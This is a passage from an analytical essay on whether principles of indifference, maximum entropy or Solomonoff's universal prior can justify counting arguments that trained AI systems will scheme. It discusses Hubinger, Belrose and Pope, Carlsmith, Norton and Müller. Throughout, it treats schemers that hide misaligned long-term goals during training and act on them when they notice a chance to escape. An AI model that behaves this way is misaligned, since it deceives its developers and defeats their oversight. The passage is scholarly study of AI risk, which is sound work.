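Jaynes's side replied that an average is not an event. It is a statement about what the probabilities should be, not something to which we assign a probability, so the rule about averaging over what we might learn does not apply. This reply works if the average is simply part of how someone states the problem, but it works less well if we learn the average by examining AIs, because our observations are events and we could have assigned them probabilities beforehand. Uffink concludes, in *The constraint rule of the maximum entropy principle*, that whether the two methods really conflict depends crucially on how people turn data into constraints. A commenter on the forum post *the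 zen of maxent as a generalization of bayes updates* granted that constrained maximisation might be easier than a full update and often work well, but asked why it should work well.

Teddy Seidenfeld extended the objection in *Entropy and Uncertainty* (1986). If three goals A, B and C are equally probable and we learn only that A is three times as probable as B, maximum entropy raises the probability of C from 0.33 to 0.36. It would raise C for any ratio other than 1:1, so the same puzzle arises. Seidenfeld also showed that the results depend on how finely we divide the possibilities, even when every division satisfies the same constraints. An objective Bayesian can respond by always using the finest division available, but then the results depend on the language used to describe the possibilities.

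Seidenfeld found that maximum entropy and ordinary conditioning do agree when the starting distribution is uniform and the only constraint is that some event is certain to have happened. Passing training, taken strictly, is such a constraint. Friedman and Shimony's objection therefore does not affect this use of maximum entropy, though conditioning alone would give the same answer.

### Entropy and Bertrand's chord

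Shackel and Rowbottom ask whether entropy could determine the probability of a long chord without appealing to symmetry. They note that Jaynes's paper on the problem mentions maximum entropy in its abstract but never calculates an entropy. The main difficulty they identify is that the set of chords has no measure of its own. We have to supply one by matching chords to points on a line or in a disc, and there are infinitely many ways to do so.

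Some of the resulting distributions have infinite entropy, so none of them can be the unique maximum. The method could still give an answer if they all gave long chords the same probability. But swapping the long chords with the others turns any distribution that gives long chords more than 1/2 into one that gives them less, so the only probability they could all share is 1/2. By the same reasoning, chords shorter than half the triangle's side would have to have probability 1/2, and so would chords between half the side and the whole side. But these two groups together make up the chords that are not long, so their probabilities would also have to add up to 1/2. Shackel and Rowbottom call this a "revenge paradox". If we exclude the distributions with infinite entropy, Bertrand's original problem comes back, because the distributions that are uniform in different descriptions each count as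 the maximum.

A defender of Jaynes can reply that entropy was never meant to work without m. Once we fix a finite reference measure m, no distribution has more entropy than m itself, so neither paradox can arise. If we take m from the symmetries of straight lines in a plane, the answer is 1/2. I think this reply is correct, but it means that symmetry alone determines the answer. Chechile, in *Bertrand's Paradox Resolution and Its Implications for the Bing–Fisher Problem*, claims to resolve the paradox by clarifying which variable is primary and then applying maximum entropy to that variable, but calling a variable primary amounts to choosing m.

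Shackel and Rowbottom report that Williamson is untroubled when the method fails to give a unique answer. They disagree with him, and call non-uniqueness without a supporting theory "a polite term for inconsistency". Several permissible answers may be tolerable in a counting argument if they are close together, but the bit strings and the AI with weight w show how far apart they can be.

### Priors over rewards

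Researchers who infer an agent's reward function from its behaviour have used maximum entropy to choose a prior, the distribution over rewards they assume before seeing any behaviour. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir used the principle to justify treating the rewards of different states as independent and identically distributed when nothing else is known. For someone with no opinion about the size of rewards, they proposed a uniform distribution between two limits. They also suggested normal and Laplace distributions for problems where most states have negligible reward, and a distribution with peaks at both ends for problems where a few states are the goal.

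Several familiar distributions have the greatest entropy under some constraint, if we use ordinary length as the reference measure. When we draw the utilities of three outcomes, the share of agents whose second choice is at least three quarters of the way from worst to best depends on which of these distributions we use.

| What is known about each utility | Distribution of greatest entropy | Share of agents |
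|---|---|---|
| It lies between two limits | Uniform | 0.25 |
| Its average and its average square | Normal | 0.23 |
| Its average distance from zero | Laplace | 0.24 |
| It is never negative, and its average | Exponential | 0.14 |

The second row leads to the round measure on directions of preference, so maximum entropy can support that measure too, but only if we have a reason to fix the average square. There are few such reasons for AI goals, since adding a constant to all utilities or doubling them does not change the goal.

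Later methods have mostly kept simple priors and focused on making the computation easier. In *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Chan and van der Schaar (2021) used a standard normal prior and trained a network to approximate the distribution over rewards given the demonstrations. In *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar and colleagues (2024) reduced the computation needed for sampling by sampling the long-run values of actions and calculating the rewards from them. With many demonstrations, a convenient prior is often harmless because the data outweigh it. But if two rewards explain the demonstrations equally well, more demonstrations don't change their relative probability, which depends only on the prior. This is true of the goals of a schemer and a well-meaning AI that behave identically in training.

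A larger body of research applies maximum entropy to an agent's behaviour given its goal, rather than to the goal itself. In maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, the agent has one given reward function and receives a bonus for spreading probability across its actions. If two actions have long-run values of 1 and 0 and the bonus has a weight of 1, the agent takes the better action with probability 0.73. With a weight of 0.1, it does so almost always. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brian Ziebart and colleagues, 2008) applies the same idea to learning from demonstrations. The method spreads probability over whole trajectories while matching average features of the demonstrated behaviour, such as the distance a driver covers on motorways. The multipliers that enforce those averages, the counterparts of λ, become the weights in a single estimated reward function. An agent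 can act with high entropy while its goal is completely certain, so the success of these methods doesn't support an even distribution over goals.

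## Deriving a measure from random programs

Maximum entropy cannot supply its own reference measure, so anyone who applies it to goals has to find one elsewhere. One candidate from computer science is derived by applying the principle of indifference to the bits of a program that specifies a goal, rather than to goals themselves. Ray Solomonoff worked out the mathematics in the 1960s as a theory of prediction, and it later came up in the dispute over counting arguments for scheming.

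### Coin flips on a program tape

A universal computer can imitate any other computer, given the right program. *Algorithmic probability* (Hutter, Legg and Vitanyi, 2007) describes what happens when the program comes from fair coin flips. The machine reads one bit at a time from a tape. The tape has no marker for the end of a program, so the program itself must determine when the machine stops reading. As a result, no complete program can be the beginning of a longer one.

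A given program of n bits runs exactly when the first n flips match it, which has probability 2^(−n). Several programs can produce the same output x, so the probability of x is

P(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|),

where the sum covers every program p that produces x and then halts, and |p| is the program's length in bits. This is the universal prior.

On a toy machine with only four programs, 0 and 110 both make staples the AI's goal, 10 makes it paperclips, and 111 makes it human welfare. If fair coin flips choose each bit, staples have a probability of 1/2 + 1/8 = 5/8, paperclips 1/4 and welfare 1/8. A universal machine has infinitely many programs, and some sequences of flips keep it running forever, so its probabilities add up to less than one. We can discard those runs and scale up the remaining probabilities to add up to one, but nobody can compute the exact result, because no general method can tell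 which programs halt.

The universal prior gives higher probability to objects with shorter descriptions. One hundred coin flips, recorded as 1s and 0s, would produce all 1s with probability 2^(−100), the same as any other sequence of that length. But a short program can print a hundred 1s, so the universal prior makes that sequence far more probable than a typical one. Leonid Levin proved that the prior probability of x, P(x), is within a constant factor of 2^(−K(x)), where K(x), the Kolmogorov complexity of x, is the length of the shortest program that produces it. Programs for a goal other than the shortest one therefore raise its probability by at most a constant factor.

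Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, reaches the same weights by counting. The argument starts with all 2^100 strings of 100 bits being equally likely. If the machine stops reading after a certain 10-bit program, the other 90 bits can be anything, so 2^90 strings run that program and its share is 2^(−10). A 40-bit program gets only 2^60 strings, a share of 2^(−40). Equal weights on strings therefore give very unequal weights on goals, without the choice of average length that maximum entropy required.

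Symmetry singles out one probability measure on infinite binary tapes. Flipping the bits at suitable positions turns any tape into any other. These flips form a compact group that acts transitively on the tapes, and the only probability distribution they all leave unchanged is the one that sets each bit by an independent fair coin toss. This argument is as good as the one for the roulette wheel. But it gives a measure over tapes, and a measure over goals also requires a machine that turns tapes into goals.

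### Is this still indifference?

In the comments on Belrose and Pope's *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger used this derivation to defend a form of counting. Belrose and Pope had argued that counting wrongly predicts that networks will memorise their training data. Hubinger answered that their count leaves out the bits that do nothing.

As an invented example, suppose a program that has learned the rule behind the data takes 20 bits, and a program that memorises the data takes 40 bits, plus 60 more for its arbitrary answers to everything else. Of all 100-bit strings, 2^80 begin with the 20-bit program and 2^60 begin with the memoriser's first 40 bits. The single program with the rule is therefore about a million times as probable as all 2^60 versions of the memoriser combined, so this way of counting predicts that networks will generalise.

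For scheming, Hubinger thinks the same method gives the opposite result. Suppose it takes 30 bits to specify an objective that makes an AI perform well without scheming. A schemer can have any long-term objective, so suppose also that 20 bits make the program pursue some long-term objective and 15 more specify which one. Each scheming objective then takes 35 bits and is 1/32 as probable as the non-scheming one, but there are 2^15 of them, so together they are 1,024 times as probable. Hubinger doesn't specify the numbers, and the argument requires only that the part all schemers share is shorter than the non-schemer's objective.

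Another commenter pointed out that this assumes a single non-scheming objective. An AI could have any of many objectives that correlate almost perfectly with reward, and if there were 1,024 such objectives of 30 bits each, the schemers' advantage would vanish. Hubinger agreed, and said he had chosen the simplest possible model to show that the reasoning was consistent.

One of the essay's two authors replied that "indifference over infinite bitstrings" was a misnomer, because no probability distribution can treat all infinite strings equally and giving short programs more weight builds in a substantive assumption. Hubinger answered that the derivation assumes only that each new bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and that the weights follow from this. The author knew the derivation and still would not call the result indifference, but allowed that the disagreement might be about terminology.

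I think Hubinger is right about the tape. Fair coin flips give every infinite string the same probability, zero, and all opening stretches of the same length equal probability. The author is right that the result contains a substantive assumption, but that assumption lies in the choice of machine, which determines which goals have short programs.

The author also objected that nothing about Turing machines, the idealised computers in this theory, has to carry over to neural networks. The author accepted that the universal prior could lead to scheming, but took this as a reason not to use it as a model of deep learning. Hubinger called simplicity a reasonable first approximation, given that networks generally don't memorise, and said that Solomonoff's theory was not his actual reason for expecting scheming. He compared the mathematics to a proof checker, which can catch a bad step but cannot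 confirm the assumptions. To choose a universal machine, he would look for one whose prior generalises as well as real machine learning does. That is sensible, but it gives up the claim to a privileged measure, because he would be choosing the machine to fit evidence about trained networks.

A later commenter in the dispute argued that the counting and simplicity arguments are equivalent. The counting argument is that the list "the goal is aardvark", "the goal is abacus" and so on is much longer than a list whose only entry is "the goal is helpfulness". The simplicity argument is that "the goal is" is a shorter string than "the goal is helpfulness", and whatever random bits come next in memory can complete it. In the invented example, the 2^15 objectives of 35 bits have a combined weight exactly equal to that of the 20 bits they share, so the two arguments agree, but only for a machine that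 treats random bits as a goal. A machine could instead treat an unfilled slot as an instruction to be helpful, and then "the goal is" would be a short description of helpfulness.

### One goal in two languages

The goal of promoting human welfare might take 10 bits to write in a programming language with a built-in term for human welfare, and 40 bits in one where a programmer has to define it from scratch. If we count only the shortest program, the goal's weight is about one in a thousand in the first language and one in a trillion in the second, which is a difference of a factor of 2^30, or about a billion.

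The main reassurance is the invariance theorem. For any two universal machines U and V, there is a constant c such that

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c for every x.

The proof uses a translator, a program that makes U imitate V. Putting the translator in front of V's shortest program for x gives a program for x on U, so K_U(x) exceeds K_V(x) by at most the translator's length. The same argument works in the other direction, and c is the length of the longer translator. Changing the machine therefore changes probabilities by at most a multiplicative constant, as MathWorld's *Algorithmic Probability* states, and this constant is 2^c.

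The theorem limits how the disagreement grows, since c is the same for all goals, however complicated. If c is 1,000, a goal that takes a million bits on one machine takes between 999,000 and 1,001,000 on the other, a difference of at most 0.1%. But its probability can change by a factor of 2^1,000. One goal can gain while another loses, so the ratio between two goals' probabilities can change by a factor of up to 2^2,000, which can reverse which goal is more probable. The theorem also sets no upper limit on c, because there are always machines that need longer translators. Hutter describes a constant of 100 as reasonable, and "maybe even" one of 2^30. A constant of 100 allows probabilities to differ by a factor of about 10^30.

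These factors hardly matter for prediction in the long run. Hutter and colleagues report Solomonoff's theorem that, if any computable process μ generates the data, the expected squared errors of a predictor based on the universal prior add up to at most K(μ)(ln 2)/2. A 1,000-bit translator raises this limit by about 350, which is negligible over a million predictions.

No such help is available for an argument about a single AI's goal. Hutter concedes that predictions for sequences shorter than a typical translator can be arbitrary, and a counting argument starts with no data. Data from training also wouldn't distinguish a schemer from a well-meaning AI that behaves identically in training. Hutter's remedy is to give the machine all our scientific knowledge before it makes a prediction. For AI goals, this would include what we know about training.

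### Müller's random walk between computers

In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* (2010), Markus Müller tried to remove the dependence on the machine altogether. He begins with an extreme example. If s is the result of a million coin tosses, an ordinary universal computer almost certainly gives it a probability of about 2^(−1,000,000). A second computer prints s if its first input bit is 0, and otherwise passes the rest of its input to the ordinary computer. It is universal too, but it gives s a probability above 1/2. If s were the code for some peculiar goal, this computer would make that goal more probable than all others together.

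The second computer seems contrived, and Müller looked for a mathematical reason to give it less weight. He noticed that it can imitate the ordinary computer after reading a single 1, whereas the ordinary computer needs about a million bits of instructions to imitate it. Perhaps unnatural computers are hard to imitate in general.

He turned this idea into a random walk. After reading a bit, a computer processes the remaining input as some computer would, possibly a different one. The walk moves to that computer, reads another random bit, and repeats the process, avoiding moves to computers that are not universal. The walk would rarely visit the contrived computer. If it had a stationary distribution, meaning a set of probabilities over computers that stays the same after another step, those probabilities could serve as weights. Averaging the universal priors of all the computers with these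 weights would give a prior that did not depend on any one machine.

Müller proved that no stationary distribution exists over all universal computers. He constructed an endless series of them, M₁, M₂, M₃ and so on. After reading i bits, Mᵢ turns into an ordinary universal computer if all the bits are 0, and into Mᵢ₊₁ otherwise. A walk that starts at M₁ stays on this path forever with probability

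(1 − 1/2)(1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/8)… ≈ 0.289.

So the walk has at least that chance of never returning to M₁. Because every universal computer can reach every other, this implies that the walk's long-run share of time at any particular computer is zero.

He also gave a second proof, which uses symmetry. Applying any computable renaming of outputs, such as swapping every 0 and 1, to all universal computers gives the same set of computers and does not affect which of them imitate which. A stationary distribution would therefore give an output and its renamed version the same probability. But renamings can turn any output into infinitely many others, so each would have to have probability zero. As with the relabellings of the interval from 0 to 1, the group of renamings is too large for any usable measure.

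Some smaller sets of computers do have a stationary distribution. In Müller's example, every computer in the set resets to one chosen machine whenever a chosen string appears in its input. The resulting probabilities depend on both choices, and the chosen machine's probability is at least 2^(−n) if the string has n bits. There also can't be a unique natural set, because renaming the outputs of any set that works gives another that works equally well.

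Müller concludes that every attempt to remove the dependence on the machine must fail, because nothing in the mathematics determines which string should stand for which object. His theorems cover only his own construction, and his argument for the general claim is informal but convincing. Facts about how a neural network stores goals could still favour a particular code, but those facts, rather than indifference, would then justify the choice.

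### Recoding and regrouping

Hutter makes the best case for the universal prior by comparing how it and a uniform prior behave when the description changes. A uniform prior over the weight w that an AI puts on human welfare is not uniform over w². The universal prior gives each computable value of w a prior weight of about 2^(−K(w)). Short programs convert w into w² and back, so w and w² have nearly the same complexity K, and the prior weights are nearly the same whether we describe the goal by w or by w².

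"Nearly" again means up to a constant factor. If each conversion takes 20 bits, the weight of a value can change by a factor of up to about a million. The uniform distributions over w and w² gave probabilities of scheming that differed by only a factor of two, so this guarantee is too weak to choose between them.

The prior handles finer divisions of the possibilities better. In one of Hutter's examples, ravens are either black or not, and all proportions of black ravens are equally likely, so the probability that more than half are black is 1/2. If we divide the other ravens into white and coloured, and treat all combinations of the three proportions as equally likely, the probability falls to 1/4. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) notes that requiring invariance under every regrouping makes a predictor unacceptably overconfident. Hutter finds that only one limiting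 case within a standard family of priors treats all groupings alike. For two colours, this is the density 1/(θ(1 − θ)), where θ is the proportion of black ravens. Jaynes derived this density for a population in total confusion, and after a single black raven it gives probability 1 that the next will be black.

The universal prior avoids this overconfidence and keeps the weight of a group roughly constant when we split it into more outcomes. Suppose a program needs 20 bits to favour some state in Thorstad's Dreamland and 6 more to pick one of 64 dreams. Each dream has a weight of 2^(−26), and the 64 together have 2^(−20). With 128 dreams, picking one takes another bit, so each dream's weight halves and the total stays the same. Under permutation invariance, adding dreams made it more likely that the AI's favourite outcome was a dream. Hutter proves that the total stays the same up to a constant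 factor for any simple way of grouping, which I think is an advantage over equal weights.

These results are consistent with Müller's. Hutter sets the constants aside for most of his paper, then lists them and the dependence on the machine among the remaining problems, and refers readers to an early version of Müller's work. The meaning of "simple" in his theorem also depends on the machine, since a recoding that takes 20 bits on one machine may take a million on another.

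### What the prior would imply for schemers

If we accept the universal prior, a longer list of possible scheming goals does not by itself make scheming more probable, because the goals share a roughly fixed total probability. The probability of scheming depends on how many bits it takes to give a program some long-term goal, compared with how many it takes to specify the non-scheming objectives that also score well in training.

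Each bit of difference in length changes the odds by a factor of two. If the schemers' shared part takes 20 bits and the only non-scheming objective takes 40, the odds are about a million to one in favour of scheming. If a language with a convenient built-in term shortens that objective to 10 bits, the odds are about a thousand to one against. A useful answer would require knowing these lengths to within a few bits, but under the invariance theorem they can vary by hundreds of bits between languages.

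Both sides of the dispute have appealed to simplicity because the word has several meanings. Those who expect scheming usually mean the simplicity of the goal, since a schemer can have almost any goal, including a very simple one. Hubinger adds that networks generalise by finding simple patterns in their data instead of memorising it, and that deception is a simple strategy that would account for a lot of data. Belrose and Pope cite the same success at generalising as evidence against scheming. They also think a schemer's behaviour is complicated, because the schemer has to follow chains of reasoning and change what it does abruptly when it notices a chance to escape.

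Carlsmith, in a comment on the essay, agreed that simplicity arguments for scheming are weak. He thought the extra reasoning that scheming requires mattered more than the simpler goals it allows. The universal prior counts only a program's length, so it doesn't penalize a schemer for the time it spends keeping track of both the truth and its cover story. If we also divide each program's weight by its running time, a schemer that takes four times as long loses two bits of its advantage. Hubinger himself usually prefers priors that limit computation.

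Belrose and Pope also object to defining simplicity as a short description. An efficient language gives short descriptions to likely hypotheses, so "simple" in such a language just means "likely". To choose that language, we would already have to know which goals training tends to produce.

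## Judging whether ignorance or training justifies the symmetry

Suppose someone has found a symmetry group for goals and the one probability distribution that it leaves unchanged. That distribution might guide our beliefs about a trained AI because we know equally little about each of the cases the group exchanges, or because the process that produces goals treats those cases alike. Norton (2008), in *Ignorance and Indifference*, separates these two kinds of symmetry and thinks the second, physical kind is the more reliable guide for dice and darts.

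Symmetric ignorance can justify equal probabilities even when the process that produces the outcomes is not symmetric. Suppose a bent coin lands on one particular side 90% of the time, and nobody has told us which side. Then 1/2 is a sensible probability for heads on the next toss. But a fair coin gives between 40 and 60 heads in 100 tosses about 96% of the time, and this coin would almost never do so. Similarly, someone who knows nothing about how training shapes goals might think a single AI is equally likely to want welfare or staples. That would be no reason to expect half of a hundred AIs, all trained in the same way, to want staples.

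### Two swaps that leave no probability

Norton argues that no probability distribution can represent complete ignorance. He accepts Jaynes's idea that beliefs should stay the same when we swap two descriptions that differ only in notation. To make the idea as safe as possible, he applies it to self-inverting transformations, in which the same operation turns each description into the other.

Suppose that all we know about a quantity w is that it lies between 0 and 1. One self-inverting transformation replaces w with 1 − w. Another replaces it with

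1 − √(2w − w²).

Both swaps reverse the order of the numbers. The first turns 0.4 into 0.6, and the second turns 0.4 into 0.2. If both swaps leave our probabilities unchanged, w is as likely to be above 0.4 as below 0.6, and also as likely to be above 0.4 as below 0.2. So w is as likely to be below 0.6 as below 0.2, which means the range in between has probability zero. Starting from 0.2 instead gives zero probability to the range from 0.4 to 0.8, and other starting points do the same for the rest. The earlier proof that no usable measure is unchanged by every relabelling needed an enormous group, but Norton needs only two swaps.

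One objection is that the second swap has no meaning if w is an AI's weight on human welfare. Replacing w with 1 − w swaps welfare and staples, but the second swap is a symmetry only for someone who doesn't know what w measures. Norton expects this kind of reply. He finds it far-fetched that a feature of one description should single it out, and adds that a sufficiently ignorant person wouldn't know about the feature anyway. He is right about complete ignorance, but people who argue about AI goals know what their variables mean. Anyone who accepts one symmetry and rejects another is relying on such knowledge, and should say what it is.

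Norton is also stricter than Jaynes about units. The density 1/r for exchange rates relies on Jaynes's view that the choice of unit doesn't affect what anyone knows. Norton objects that an observer who measures in seconds and one who measures in minutes can both know that the first one's numbers are 60 times the second's, so their positions differ. Swapping welfare and staples, which turns r into 1/r, meets his standard if nothing else distinguishes the two. This symmetry is better justified than the change of units, but it determines less, because it allows infinitely many densities besides 1/r, as Norton shows for the ratio of wine to water.

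### One degree of belief for everything

Norton would keep the symmetries and give up probability. Suppose the possible goals are welfare, staples and paperclips, and we have no reason to favour any of them, so each gets the same degree of belief, I. If we merge staples and paperclips into "office supplies" and still have no reason to favour either remaining goal, those two also get equal degrees of belief. Nothing about welfare has changed, so its degree is still I, and office supplies must also get I. Probabilities cannot do this, because welfare would need a probability of 1/3 before the merger and 1/2 after it. Norton concludes that in complete ignorance every claim that could be either true or false gets the same degree of belief, even when one claim is part of another.

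He reaches the same result from negation, with a story about a coded message. We expect the message "sea", and then learn that the sender used another codebook, in which the same number means "not sea". If we are really ignorant, this does not change our belief.

"The AI schemes for staples", "the AI schemes for some goal or other" and "the AI does not scheme" would all get the same degree of belief. The counting argument would then fail, because a larger number of scheming goals would not make scheming more probable.

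Norton acknowledges that, under this proposal, degrees of belief do not add up the way probabilities do, and the ordinary rule for learning from evidence does not change them. A developer could watch an AI pass thousands of tests and, within this state of belief, be unable to become more confident about its goal. Norton thinks this state is useful for reasoning about physical systems that do not follow deterministic laws, but a developer deciding whether to release an AI needs degrees of belief that change with evidence.

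Another option is to represent ignorance by a set of probability distributions. Norton rejects this as an indirect imitation, since each distribution in the set is still additive and ignorance is not. Sets do help with decisions, though, as an exchange under the May 2026 LessWrong post on counting arguments illustrates. The post's author refused to give even odds on questions about which we are deeply ignorant. A commenter imagined a bet that pays a billion dollars if superintelligent AI spares humanity and costs one cent if it does not. Accepting it, the commenter pointed out, implies some view about the probability. The author then described a reluctance to bet near even odds that fades as the odds become more extreme. Someone whose probabilities for a friendly AI range from 0.2 to 0.8 would behave like this, betting on friendliness only if the bet pays more than four dollars for each dollar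 at risk. Such a person can act without a privileged measure, but cannot conclude that scheming is probable.

### Defending indifference

According to *A Defense of the Principle of Indifference* (2010), the philosopher Roger White defends the principle by arguing that in the famous paradoxes we have more reason to believe some possibilities than others.

White's reasoning applies to w and w². Divide the range of w² into four equal quarters. The weight w is below one half exactly when w² is in the first quarter. If our evidence is symmetric between the two halves of w, we have no more reason to believe that w² is in the first quarter than in the other three together. If it is also symmetric between the quarters of w², we have no more reason to believe that w² is in the first quarter than in the second. Together, these imply that we have no more reason to believe that w² is in the last three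 quarters than in the second alone. This is absurd, because the last three include the second and two others. The argument does not use probability, so on his view the principle is not at fault, and at least one of the claims about symmetric evidence must be false.

Norton accepts the conclusion that White treats as absurd, because he gives a claim and its parts the same degree of belief. White has the better case, at least for anyone who has to act, because everybody would prefer a ticket that pays if w² is in any of the last three quarters of its range to one that pays only if w² is in the second quarter.

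*A Defense of the Principle of Indifference* also supports the principle, but finds that White's defence relies on false premises and gives up something that supporters of the principle probably value just as much. Someone could question one step, the chaining of comparisons. Two neighbouring shades of paint can look identical, and so can the next two, although the first and last look different. "No more reason to believe" might similarly fail to carry over from one comparison to the next.

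Even if White is right, his defence doesn't help to choose a measure. It implies that the evidence cannot be symmetric in both w and w², but it doesn't determine which symmetry to give up.

Carlsmith defends something weaker than the principle by asking Belrose and Pope a practical question. If one of 1,000 people in a town is a murderer, what is the probability that it is Mortimer P. Snodgrass? Most of us would spread our suspicion widely, even though nobody built the town to make murderers equally common in every house. One of the two replied that a detective would do better to use what is known about the suspects. That author still considered it tolerable to spread suspicion evenly over people, because the aim of convicting the right person settles how to divide the possibilities, but saw no similarly justified way to divide up goals. This answer seems right, and it also explains why the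 murder case is easy, since nobody disputes what counts as one suspect.

### When training treats goals alike

The other possible justification is that training itself respects the symmetry. *An empirical approach to symmetry and probability* (2010) argues that predictions from symmetry succeed for empirical reasons, and that symmetries we can identify without experience need never constrain our probabilities, even our initial ones.

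Jaynes partly agreed. He wrote that his method cannot guarantee that poker hands will come out in the predicted proportions. It can prove that if they do not, the chance of a given hand depends on the order of the deck before the shuffle, and players would then say that somebody had not shuffled the cards properly. Keeping some aspect of that order takes very fine control, which an ordinary player lacks, as did the tosser of straws.

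Comparing training to a shuffle is a problem for anyone who wants a symmetric measure over goals, because developers train models specifically to make some goals more likely than others. The useful question is which differences between goals affect training. The rest of this discussion extends Jaynes's condition to a case he did not consider, so it is analysis rather than an established result.

Training most directly affects goals that lead to different behaviour during training. An AI with the goal of collecting gold coins scores higher than one with the goal of throwing them away, so nobody should treat these goals as interchangeable.

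Training can also favour one of two goals that score equally well. A commenter on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* describes a 2023 experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. The agent learned to go right. When the researchers moved the coin in only a couple of percent of the training episodes, the problem disappeared. Nobody had intended the agent to learn "go right", and the reward did not favour it, but something about the network or the game did. Grooves in a floor would likewise prevent an unskilled person tossing straws from producing Jaynes's distribution.

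Jaynes's two equations help make the requirement precise. A language model receives each word as an arbitrary number, and developers draw its starting parameters at random without regard to which number stands for which word. Suppose "staples" and "paperclips" each have one number, and somebody swaps the two words everywhere in the training data. Training on the swapped data is then exactly as likely to produce an AI whose goal is paperclips as training on the original data is to produce one whose goal is staples. This is only a transformation equation, and it would hold equally for "staples" and "welfare".

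The symmetry equation also requires that the exchange leave the data the same in every respect that affects the AI's goal. This may be roughly true for staples and paperclips, since people write similar things about both. It is plainly false for staples and welfare, because people write about them very differently and developers reward AIs for serving people.

Some symmetries in training are exact. In a simple layered network, swapping two hidden units along with all their connections changes neither what the network computes nor how likely training is to produce it. But the swap only relabels the units, so we cannot use this symmetry to infer which goals are more common.

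| What we exchange | Does the training score differ? | Does anything else in training differ? | What the symmetry would determine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two hidden units in one layer | No | No | Nothing about goals |
| Staples and paperclips as the final goals of two schemers | No | Perhaps slightly | How the schemers' probability divides among them |
| The coin and the right-hand end, when they always coincide | No | Yes, since the agent learned to go right | The odds between the two goals, but the symmetry fails |
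| A schemer's goal and a well-meaning AI's goal | No, if schemers perform equally well | Probably, including the words in the data and the extra reasoning that scheming takes | The share of schemers, but the symmetry has little support |

The second and fourth rows matter most for the counting argument. Suppose an AI may want welfare, staples, paperclips or stamps, and schemes unless it wants welfare. If all four goals are interchangeable, the probability of scheming is 3/4. If only the last three are interchangeable, each gets a third of the total probability of scheming, but that total can be anything from 0 to 1. Training might preserve the symmetry among staples, paperclips and stamps, but this only determines how probability is divided among schemers. Determining how common schemers are requires a symmetry between welfare and the other goals, which training is least likely to preserve.

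### A test with addition problems

Belrose and Pope's overfitting example shows how badly a symmetric measure can fail when training does not have the same symmetry. A network overfits when it matches the training data but fails on new cases. The example comes from a 2022 experiment in which Caballero and colleagues trained a network to add pairs of four-digit numbers.

There are 10,000 × 10,000 = 100,000,000 such problems, if we include numbers with leading zeros, and 19,999 possible sums. A mapping that assigns one of these sums to every problem can therefore take

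19,999^100,000,000 ≈ 1.10 × 10^430,100,828

different forms. The network saw 992 problems in training. Fixing the answers to those still leaves 19,999^(100,000,000 − 992) mappings, or about 2.75 × 10^430,096,561.

If all possible mappings from problems to answers are equally likely, one that fits the training data gets an unseen problem right about once in 20,000 tries. Belrose and Pope found that the share of mappings that get more than half of the unseen problems right was too small for standard software to compute. A standard approximation puts it at about one in 10^185,000,000. Yet the trained network generalised to new problems.

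The symmetry behind this prediction is exact. For any single problem, we can exchange any two of the 19,999 answers. These exchanges generate a finite group that can turn any mapping into any other, so the uniform distribution is the only one they leave unchanged. The prediction fails because training does not treat the answers alike. Under the uniform distribution, the answers to different problems are independent, so the 992 known answers carry no information about the rest. A person who held to this distribution could never learn to add from examples. Assigning independent utilities to similar worlds had the same defect.

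Belrose and Pope argue that the networks can represent mappings that fail on new cases. They cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately trained image classifiers that fit their training data but did badly on other data. The resulting parameters were usually close to those that ordinary training finds. In one demonstration, ordinary training ended at a network with 98.5% accuracy on new data, surrounded by others that fit the training data perfectly well but scored below 53% on new data (guessing would score 50%). Counting mappings also implies that wider networks should do worse, because they can represent more bad mappings, but they usually do better.

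Carlsmith accepts that his style of reasoning would have given overfitting a "hefty" probability before anyone had looked, and he thinks that would have been reasonable. He returns to the example of Bob, whose choice of restaurant we had to guess from the number of each kind in town. Suppose the town also has 1,000 cinemas and 100 golf courses, and we learn that Bob spent last week's free time playing golf. This shows that Bob likes golf, but it tells us little about whether he prefers Chinese or Mexican food. Similarly, learning that networks do not overfit need not tell us whether training favours schemers. To connect the two, someone would have to name a property that training favours and schemers lack. Simplicity is the usual candidate for a property that training favours, but people disagree about whether schemers have it.

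This reply protects the hazy counting argument but not the strict one. A person who gives overfitting a probability of 0.9 can drop the idea after a few experiments. The uniform distribution over mappings gave the actual result a probability so low that no amount of ordinary evidence could make up for it, which is a decisive reason to reject that distribution. But Carlsmith is right that this failure doesn't directly lower the probability of scheming. It removes one reason to think scheming is common, and any low estimate needs its own evidence.

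### Counting parameters instead of mappings

Hubinger answers the test by arguing that Belrose and Pope counted in the wrong space. Many parameter settings can compute the same mapping, and some mappings are computed by far more settings than others. He accepts counting over the parameters of real networks, but says that nobody understands them well enough to do it effectively, so he used random programs in his calculation as a simpler substitute.

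Another participant replied that the correct version would use the distribution from which developers draw the starting parameters, and so would not rest on indifference. If developers draw each parameter from a normal distribution with a known spread, that distribution is a fact about training and does not need to be justified by ignorance.

Recent experiments have tested how far such a measure predicts what networks learn. The volume hypothesis is that, among parameter settings that fit the training data, those that also do well on new data take up much more space than those that don't. If so, random sampling should generalise nearly as well as gradient descent, the usual training method, which adjusts the parameters in small steps to reduce errors. In one earlier study, researchers drew random settings until they found some that fitted up to 32 examples, and these did worse than networks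 trained by gradient descent. Another study, with much more data, found that settings that did about as well as trained networks or better took up most of the space, although in one case the effect disappeared for very wide networks.

Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, examined the range in between. They used three small image classifiers, with about 76,000 to 152,000 parameters that could each be only 1 or −1, and training sets of 30, 300 and 600 images of handwritten digits or clothing. There were too many parameter settings to check them all, so they estimated how many settings produce each combination of training and test accuracy. They used a random walk that flipped a few parameters at a time and became less likely to revisit combinations it had already visited often. The corrections needed to keep the visits even gave them the estimates. The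 advantage of gradient descent over random sampling generally shrank as the training set grew.

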